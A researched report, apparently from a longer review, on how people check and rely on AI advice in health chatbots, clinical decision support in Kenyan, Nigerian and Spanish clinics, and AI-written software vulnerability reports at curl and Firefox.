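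Naming the right condition doesn't guarantee the right decision either. In the example Bean and colleagues use to explain their method, a participant is told that a headache might be meningitis and chooses urgent primary care. The condition is scored as correct, but the patient needed emergency care.

### What people go by

Laypeople can rarely check medical advice against their own knowledge, so many judge it by how it sounds. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better test, holding back some symptoms and then checking whether the chatbot's suggestions fitted the ones held back.

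A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it has missed an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases and asked them to rate their confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated.

People may also respond to a chatbot's manner. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey in which 2,002 American adults found chatbots more human and less biased than search engines, but less useful.

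Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial had some sense of when they were right, since they were more confident in their correct choices. But those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though GPT-4o had not helped them choose better. They may have trusted chatbots anyway because nobody told them how they had done.

### How often people check

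In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in several countries about where they had looked for health information in the past year. Sixty-three had used a chatbot.

| Source | Users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
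| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Yun and Bickmore conclude that people are more cautious with chatbots. The last column fits that conclusion, but the one before it doesn't, since chatbot users checked the advice less than users of the other sources in the table. Some may simply have ignored the advice and had no reason to check it. The survey also didn't establish whether the advice was right, so it can't show whether people relied on it appropriately.

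The 19.4% figure comes from only 63 chatbot users, surveyed in May 2024, and could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. Respondents gave chatbots the same median scores for accuracy and trustworthiness as search engines and health websites (four out of five), so low trust doesn't explain why fewer followed chatbots' advice.

Of the 16 people who described how they checked a chatbot's information, most used a Google search or an established health website, and none mentioned asking a health professional. Of the 132 people who checked information from a search engine, 40 had asked a health professional.

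Records of real conversations show that users also check answers by questioning the chatbot itself. Biswas and Lin, whose data cover all subjects, not just health, found that much of this questioning occurred in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in at least 70% of their relevant replies, compared with 28.7% overall.

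The wording of an answer was only weakly related to whether users questioned it. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was only about 10% higher after an answer that expressed uncertainty. The features of an answer predicted the user's reaction barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.55). A hedge in a chatbot's answer is therefore unlikely to make many people check it. People who do ask "Are you sure?" get their reassurance from the same system that may have made the mistake.

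### Sick people at home and well people at the doctor's

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage leaves a sick person at home or makes them wait too long, and over-triage sends someone to a doctor or hospital unnecessarily. Over-triage can harm other patients by adding to crowding in emergency departments. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, cites evidence that such crowding is associated with delays and worse outcomes.

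In the most widely reported test of 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, 60 written cases in 16 variations each (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). It under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care. The AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* notes that it did better on cases of intermediate urgency. The over-triage was also mild, since ChatGPT Health sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room and mostly gave advice such as booking a doctor's appointment (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

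In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A doctor would notice the conflict and reject the advice, but a patient who doesn't know what the signs mean would probably follow it.

The 51.6% figure represents 33 errors in 64 answers about only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors, and a clinician who reviewed the cases did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

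Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the four cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the format of the question and the answer.

| Question | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | Letter from A to D, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the exam instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
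| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 20.8% |

None of the free-text answers told the patient to stay at home. For ketoacidosis, they typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient couldn't test. The scoring treated this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In a small check, one clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe.

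The safety of such an answer also depends on what the patient does with it. In about 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study struggled to pick the right medical condition from two or three, so some patients would probably get conditional advice wrong too.

Across all 60 cases, the six models' free-text answers were not urgent enough (under-triage) in 9.5% of ratings and too cautious in 11.8%. Under-triage was 14.3% when the description contained only symptoms and 4.7% when it also included measurements such as blood results. This is a concern because people at home usually have only symptoms to report.

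*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares more recent chatbots on questions about breathing problems and also gives both rates.

| Chatbot | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases | Over-triage, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22.0% | 7.3% |

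These rates are far below the headline figures for ChatGPT Health, but those figures covered only the most and least urgent cases. ChatGPT Health gave acceptable answers 80.0% of the time on the 60 original cases in their standard form, close to the 81.8% for Fraile Navarro and colleagues' six models. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from counting different cases.

How users respond to a chatbot's advice can matter more than its rate of under-triage or over-triage. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms, 20 of them have an emergency, and the chatbot under-triages 8% of the emergencies and over-triages 5% of the other cases. It would miss one or two emergencies and alarm 49 people unnecessarily. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of AI triage tools, not all of them chatbots, cites a study in which 60% of over-triaged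 users intended to follow the advice. At that rate, about 29 of the 49 would seek care they didn't need.

The same review cites another study in which 53% of patients classed as emergencies by a tool did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. If people with real emergencies ignored the advice as often, about ten of the 18 who were correctly warned would stay away. The number is probably lower, because some patients in that study may not have had an emergency. Still, under-reliance could leave more sick people at home than the chatbot's failures to spot emergencies.

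### OpenAI's response

OpenAI objected to the ChatGPT Health test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access, and that it was still working on safety. Riddle reports that OpenAI responded to Bean and colleagues' trial by saying that the researchers had used an older model and that the company had since addressed some of the problems. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began offering Health in ChatGPT to users across the United States in July 2026, and they can connect their medical records to it.

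Fraile Navarro and colleagues also object, reasonably, that the original test told the chatbot to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information. But when Bean and colleagues let real people have full conversations with chatbots, the chatbots did worse than they did alone. Conversation helps only if someone asks the right questions, and in that trial neither the users nor the chatbots reliably did.

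### Newer chatbots and real symptoms

A chatbot can make up for what users leave out by asking them questions. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked questions before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers checked the results for 517 users who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional.

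The four interviewing chatbots were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let users lead. The correct diagnosis was among the top five in 77.5% of cases when the chatbot used standard medical questions and in 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbots.

This is good evidence that better questions lead to better diagnoses, but Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists, not what users did next, and had no comparison group without AI. They attribute the poor results in Bean and colleagues' trial largely to incomplete or misleading information from users. That explains only part of the loss, because about half of it came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

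*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested an easier task. Researchers offered 5,960 American adults either a basic chatbot or one of two versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. People who used the specialised versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are users' own ratings, and nobody had to decide whether to seek care. The task fits the advice of Adam Rodman, a Harvard hospital doctor, who told Riddle that people should use chatbots before or after seeing a doctor but not to judge an emergency.

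Simulated patients can't replace real ones in such tests. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. Its results also only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

Current models have more medical knowledge than those in Bean and colleagues' trial, and a well-designed interview can get more information out of users, but it is less clear whether users now take the right advice from the answer. *CARE-Bench* recommends that when details are missing, a chatbot should ask for them and add a brief safety warning, instead of giving a long answer that mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and questions. Researchers could test the format of the final answer by repeating Bean and colleagues' scenarios with a current model that interviews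 the user, ending half the conversations with the usual list of possible conditions and half with one clear instruction about where to go and how soon.

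## Colour-coded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during each visit. Unlike a chatbot, it runs without a clinician having to ask a question. It shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up.

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. These officers treat patients of all ages for almost anything, often with no specialist to consult. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, worked much like a chatbot, and clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda replaced it in January 2025 with a version that runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness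 and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version works and what happened when clinicians used it.

### How AI Consult works

The clinician fills in the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the clinician finishes a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. An average visit produced seven or eight of these responses.

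| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | A 16-year-old with a fever, a sore throat and a positive test for streptococcus has a diagnosis of strep throat |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore | A woman with vaginal itching and discharge is getting a urine test, but a swab would be more informative |
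| Red | Possible danger | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge | A toddler with diarrhoea is getting the antibiotic metronidazole, though the stool test found no parasites |

In these examples, the clinicians ordered the swab and removed the metronidazole. They could also have acknowledged the red pop-up and changed nothing.

At first, Penda ran the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Checking after each field gives the advice earlier, but still after the clinician has written a diagnosis. Writing the diagnosis first probably makes clinicians less likely to adopt the AI's opinion without forming their own.

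### Setting the thresholds

If a tool raises too many unhelpful alerts, people start to ignore all of them, which is known as alert fatigue. In many older systems, a designer could change a number to make alerts rarer, but the system would then miss more problems. Penda adjusted its thresholds by rewriting the instructions to GPT-4o, which define each colour and give examples of red, yellow and green responses. In one example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert because a clinician can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them.

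In early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts whenever a patient history lacked details that a thorough doctor might want. These alerts weren't strictly false positives, since the details were missing and the requests for them were reasonable. But meeting every request would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too drastically, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold.

Testing also led to the other two colours. The original design had only red pop-ups, which left no way to mention smaller problems. It also showed nothing when there were no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick to show them they could continue.

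A yellow alert can flag a serious condition. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert noted his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Yellow may still have been the right colour, because many feverish babies have a fast heart rate and clinicians would soon tire of a red pop-up for each one. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is seldom wrong.

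### Feedback in both directions

Penda used complaints from surveys and online discussions to rewrite the instructions so that AI Consult no longer requested details the clinics don't routinely collect or tests they can't do. Staff also watched clinicians at work and found that responses often arrived too late to be useful, so engineers made the system faster. The delay had not shown up in testing before the launch.

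Clinicians could also give each response a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 13% of these ratings were negative in the first two weeks, and between 4% and 7% in later weeks. But clinicians rated only one response in eight, and some still complained of alert fatigue at the end of the study.

Penda also gave clinicians feedback on how they used the tool. Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response on any part of the record was still red. AI Consult ran invisibly for clinicians who didn't have access to it, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, which meant the alerts were changing very little.

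In March 2025 Penda began to show clinicians their own rates and how they ranked among colleagues. Many were surprised by their position. Experienced users coached others, and managers praised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. However, the clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end.

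Clinicians also made fewer mistakes that triggered a red alert. The share of visits with a red first response on any part of the record fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians were learning. The clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that satisfy GPT-4o, since their notes also grew longer. This matters little for vital signs, which clinicians normally have to measure before recording, but more for advice to patients, because writing the advice down is easier than discussing it with them.

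A low left-in-red rate shows that clinicians comply with alerts, but not whether they rely on them appropriately. The rate counts a clinician who rightly overrides a mistaken alert the same as one who ignores a correct alert. One clinician complained that AI Consult marked injections red even when the notes showed the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Ranking clinicians by this rate pressures them to comply even when an alert is wrong. Penda could reduce that pressure by having physicians review a sample of unresolved alerts and counting only the alerts they judge correct.

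### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues' study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors. The table covers the period from March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are approximate and are calculated from the relative and absolute reductions that the paper reports.

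| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Error rate without → with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 28% → 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 35% → 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 57% → 49% |

UCSF's *Editor's Pick* praises the study but suggests that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the results. Agreement between physicians was also low. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error at a rate of 22% to 29%, on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real improvement, so it can't easily explain the result.

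More seriously, the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of record, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because a language model had also checked the notes during the visit. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

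In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Visits to clinicians with AI Consult took longer (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0).

Korom and colleagues credit much of the improvement to coaching and personal feedback. In the first month, before these began, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI Consult and diagnostic errors 6.4% lower, and neither difference was significant. But Penda was also fixing slow responses and unreliable pop-ups during that month, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the technical fixes and how much from the coaching and feedback.

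### The randomised trial

A formal trial in Penda's clinics followed from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and serious lapses such as a missed diagnosis.

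Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The adjustment was reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics (one clinic supplied 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it). However, the evidence for a benefit is weak because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance.

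The trial was too small to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable effect for a tool that comments on notes. Co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

As in the earlier study, the records looked better. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of them. With AI Consult, the odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

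Better plans can leave outcomes unchanged, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. The toddler with diarrhoea would probably have got better with or without metronidazole. Physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most of these errors apparently cause no harm that shows within two weeks.

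The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI Consult had probably just spent weeks using it. If they had learned from it, as Korom and colleagues think, they would have kept some of the benefit. The trial also gave clinicians no added incentives to follow the alerts.

### Alerts that clinicians ignored

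An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions (71.6%) unjustified. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 decisions, so the panel must also have objected to many in which they followed only part of it. Most of the decisions the panel considered unjustified look like under-reliance. But the panel worked from records, while the clinicians saw the patients, so some clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

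The physicians in Korom and colleagues' study judged clinicians who left alerts unresolved less harshly, finding an error in only 46.2% of the diagnoses that stayed red. These physicians assessed the diagnosis, not the AI's advice, and advice can be safe and appropriate without correcting an error. The 91.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that only 8.2% of red alerts were false alarms.

### Problems that raised no alert

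Reviewing red alerts can't reveal the mistakes that the AI misses, because those mistakes raise no alert. Suppose clinicians make 100 dangerous mistakes and the AI flags only the ten most obvious. A review of its alerts would find all ten correct but leave out the other 90.

To find misses, someone has to check the cases that the AI passed. Korom and colleagues did this by comparing the physicians' ratings with the last colour for each part of the visit. The figures include visits in which AI Consult ran invisibly.

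| Part of the visit | Errors when the last colour was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about histories, diagnoses and treatments, but not about the choice of tests, where errors were about as common under green as under red. Even for treatment, physicians found an error in a third of the plans that got a green tick, which was only meant to show that no alert was coming. Some of these errors were probably differences of opinion, given how often the raters disagreed. Still, clinicians who take the tick as confirmation that a treatment is right will often be mistaken.

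Penda's patient safety reports also include misses. Staff filed 12 reports during the study's ten weeks, seven about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and five about other patients.

- In six cases, AI Consult had raised alerts that might have prevented harm. Three of the clinicians couldn't see them because they were in the group without the tool. The other three didn't notice the alerts or didn't act on them.
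- In three cases, a clinician had the tool and it failed to prevent the harm. One of these patients got a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.
- In the last three, the notes were too incomplete or the patient left too early for AI Consult to have changed the outcome.

Two patients died, and both were among the six whose records had triggered alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had it, but pop-ups were still unreliable at the time and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, and they cover only problems that someone noticed.

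### When the AI agrees with a mistake

In a separate study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinics used the older, button-operated version. The review covered everything the AI wrote, so it could find bad advice and omissions as well as bad alerts. In 3.4% of visits, the AI had made something up or got a fact wrong. In one visit, it took "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

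The physicians judged 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of them (58%). Good advice had less effect, removing or reducing the risk in only 118 (22%) of the 547 visits where the clinicians' original notes raised a safety concern. In 362 visits the AI gave helpful guidance and the clinician still went ahead with a potentially harmful plan.

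Clinicians' reluctance to change their plans, rather than a preference for harmful advice, may explain both the 58% and the 22%. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician follows such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan, and in 62% of all visits clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI. The researchers didn't report the same check for the 78 less serious cases, so this reluctance may not explain all of the difference.

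Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result. Still, the study shows that an AI can give clinicians false reassurance by agreeing with their mistakes. Red alerts don't address this risk, and in the newer version the false reassurance would appear as a green tick.

### Written feedback on care plans in Nigeria

A trial in the Nigerian city of Kano tested AI feedback without colours and checked the results more directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had 21 community health workers examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. (The ratings cover only the later patients, because a software error had at first shown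 the physicians the original plan first every time.)

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. The physicians saw little improvement. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, the share with a missing diagnosis stayed at 42.6%, and the number of useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

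Academic doctors who only read the notes of 59 selected patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about both Kenyan studies, whose raters also only read notes.

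To get a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered a test.

| Condition | Effect of the AI's feedback on tests ordered | Results of those tests |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 removed | 30 negative, 1 positive |
| Urinary infection | 15 added | 14 negative, 1 positive |
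| Anaemia | 27 added | 26 negative, 1 positive |

Dropping 30 needless malaria tests was useful. The one positive test was lost because a health worker misunderstood the AI's advice to make sure that the test was positive before giving treatment. The health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The feedback barely reduced missed cases. About 10.9% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had the condition, and the original plans included no test for most of them. After the feedback, the share of patients with undetected anaemia fell from 10.0% to 9.8%. Reviewing only the AI's suggestions would not have revealed these missed cases.

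Abaluck and colleagues found that the AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers adopted about 37% of the helpful changes and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they were barely selective. The physicians weren't always right either, since they also ordered no test for most patients with anaemia.

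Colours might have helped by showing which of the four or so suggestions mattered most. In Kenya, red indicated more errors than yellow in three of the four parts of a visit. But the two tools also differed in their instructions, users and follow-up from managers. The Nigerian health workers also knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. Penda could test the effect of colour directly by giving some clinicians the same reasons and suggested actions without the colours.

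### Suggestions during the consultation

AI Consult responds only after the clinician has written something. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, instead tested a tool that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses and questions to ask while the doctor is still talking to the patient. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with GPT-4o playing the patients.

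Doctors could name up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the tool. The comparison favours the tool somewhat, because doctors in both groups could not use search engines or reference works. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

The tool also ran invisibly in the consultations without AI support, so the researchers could see how often unaided doctors reached the same diagnosis as the AI. The table compares each doctor's first diagnosis with the AI's leading suggestions.

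| AI's leading suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it, suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing the AI's wrong suggestion probably caused only eight or nine of the 29 matching wrong diagnoses, because about 40% of doctors made the same mistake when the suggestion was hidden. Without that comparison, one might have blamed over-reliance for all 29. The increase when doctors saw wrong suggestions could also be due to chance.

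Taken at face value, the figures show that seeing the suggestions raised doctors' agreement with them by about the same amount whether the suggestions were right (18 percentage points) or wrong (16 points). Doctors benefited overall because the suggestions were right more often than wrong, and there is no sign in the figures that doctors could tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

The tool seemed to help most in the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm in the easiest, where accuracy fell by 8. Part of this pattern is an artefact of how the researchers defined difficulty. They called a case easy if doctors without the tool had done well on it, so a case those doctors got right by luck would count as easy and make the tool look harmful. Difficulty ratings from a separate group of doctors would avoid this problem and show whether the tool should give no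 advice when the diagnosis is obvious.

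## AI reports of software flaws and the evidence attached to them

People can sometimes check AI advice about software by running code. A report that a program crashes on a certain input can include a short test that supplies the input, so the reader can run it and see whether the program crashes. Few medical diagnoses can be checked so directly, and looking up a legal citation proves only that the case exists.

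AI reports of software flaws go to a program's maintainers, who look after its code. On open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, many maintainers are volunteers. Maintainers have to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability (a fault that an attacker could use to do harm), an ordinary bug or no real fault.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a program calculates averages by dividing a total by the number of items. It crashes on an empty list because it tries to divide by zero. Someone who finds this fault could send the maintainer any of four kinds of evidence.

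| Evidence | What the maintainer can verify | Cost to the maintainer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose: "It crashes on an empty list" | Nothing without studying the code | Finding the right function and following its logic | Whether the crash happens at all |
| Reproducing test: a few lines that supply an empty list | The crash happens | Often a minute or less, but more if the test needs a special set-up | Whether anyone ever uses an empty list |
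| Proposed fix: return zero for an empty list | The crash is gone and the program's other tests still pass | Running the tests and reading the change | Whether zero is the right answer |
| Machine-checked proof that the fixed program never divides by zero | No list of any length causes this fault | Running the proof checker and reading exactly what the proof claims | Whether the averages are right |

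A proof checker is a program that verifies every logical step in a proof, so the maintainer needs to read only the claim and its assumptions. The claim can still be too weak to show that the code is correct. For example, a program that returned zero for every list would satisfy the claim that it never divides by zero.

A test meant to reproduce a reported flaw is similar to the path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze, because the user can confirm the answer much faster than they could have found it. It also has the same limitation, since the flaw may still exist if the test doesn't crash the program, and the test may be a bad one.

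### False reports at curl

The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations, according to *The pressure* (2026) by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. From 2019, the project paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that, by early July 2025, about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and only about 5% had proved genuine. The rest included poor reports that might have been written with AI but showed no obvious signs of it.

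Three or four of the curl security team's seven members assessed each report, spending 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. One in every 20 reports described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours assessing reports for each genuine vulnerability it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of that time.

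In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines a typical slop report. It blamed a function that did not exist for a crash that never happened. It also included a made-up debugger session, which is supposed to record what the program was doing when it crashed. Technical output pasted into a report is therefore no better as evidence than prose, unless the maintainer can reproduce it.

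Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 and left HackerOne, the website where it received private reports. But *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

### Better reports and more work

When curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without rewards, the reports were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, and about 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*. Better AI models are probably the main reason, because the number of reports doubled and maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Ending the rewards may also have put off people who wanted easy money.

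By October, all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI in some way. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says they are typically accurate and often include good tests that reproduce the flaw, and he rejects the suggestion that curl should ignore them.

The maintainers' workload still grew. Curl received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025 and more than one a day by May 2026, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. For several days in October it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

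Finding possible flaws has become far cheaper than assessing them. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, assessing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000.

A report of a flaw in curl now takes hours or days to assess, and Stenberg says that better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to work through a plausible one even if it turns out to be false.

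The reports are also too long, often hundreds of lines with the same points repeated. Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the problem briefly in their "own human voice". Stenberg prefers a short paragraph written by a person, followed by the full report. He has the same complaint about many proposed code changes, and suspects that some contributors paste in the AI's explanation because they don't understand the change. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

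Since 26 October, curl has also handled all but the most serious reports in public. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this lets more people help assess and fix flaws, though it gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them before users get the fix.

### Reports with tests at Firefox

Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Mozilla's browser, Firefox. Three Anthropic researchers checked the first flaw Claude found before reporting it. By the time they had sent the report, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each finding, even if it wasn't clear that a crash mattered for security.

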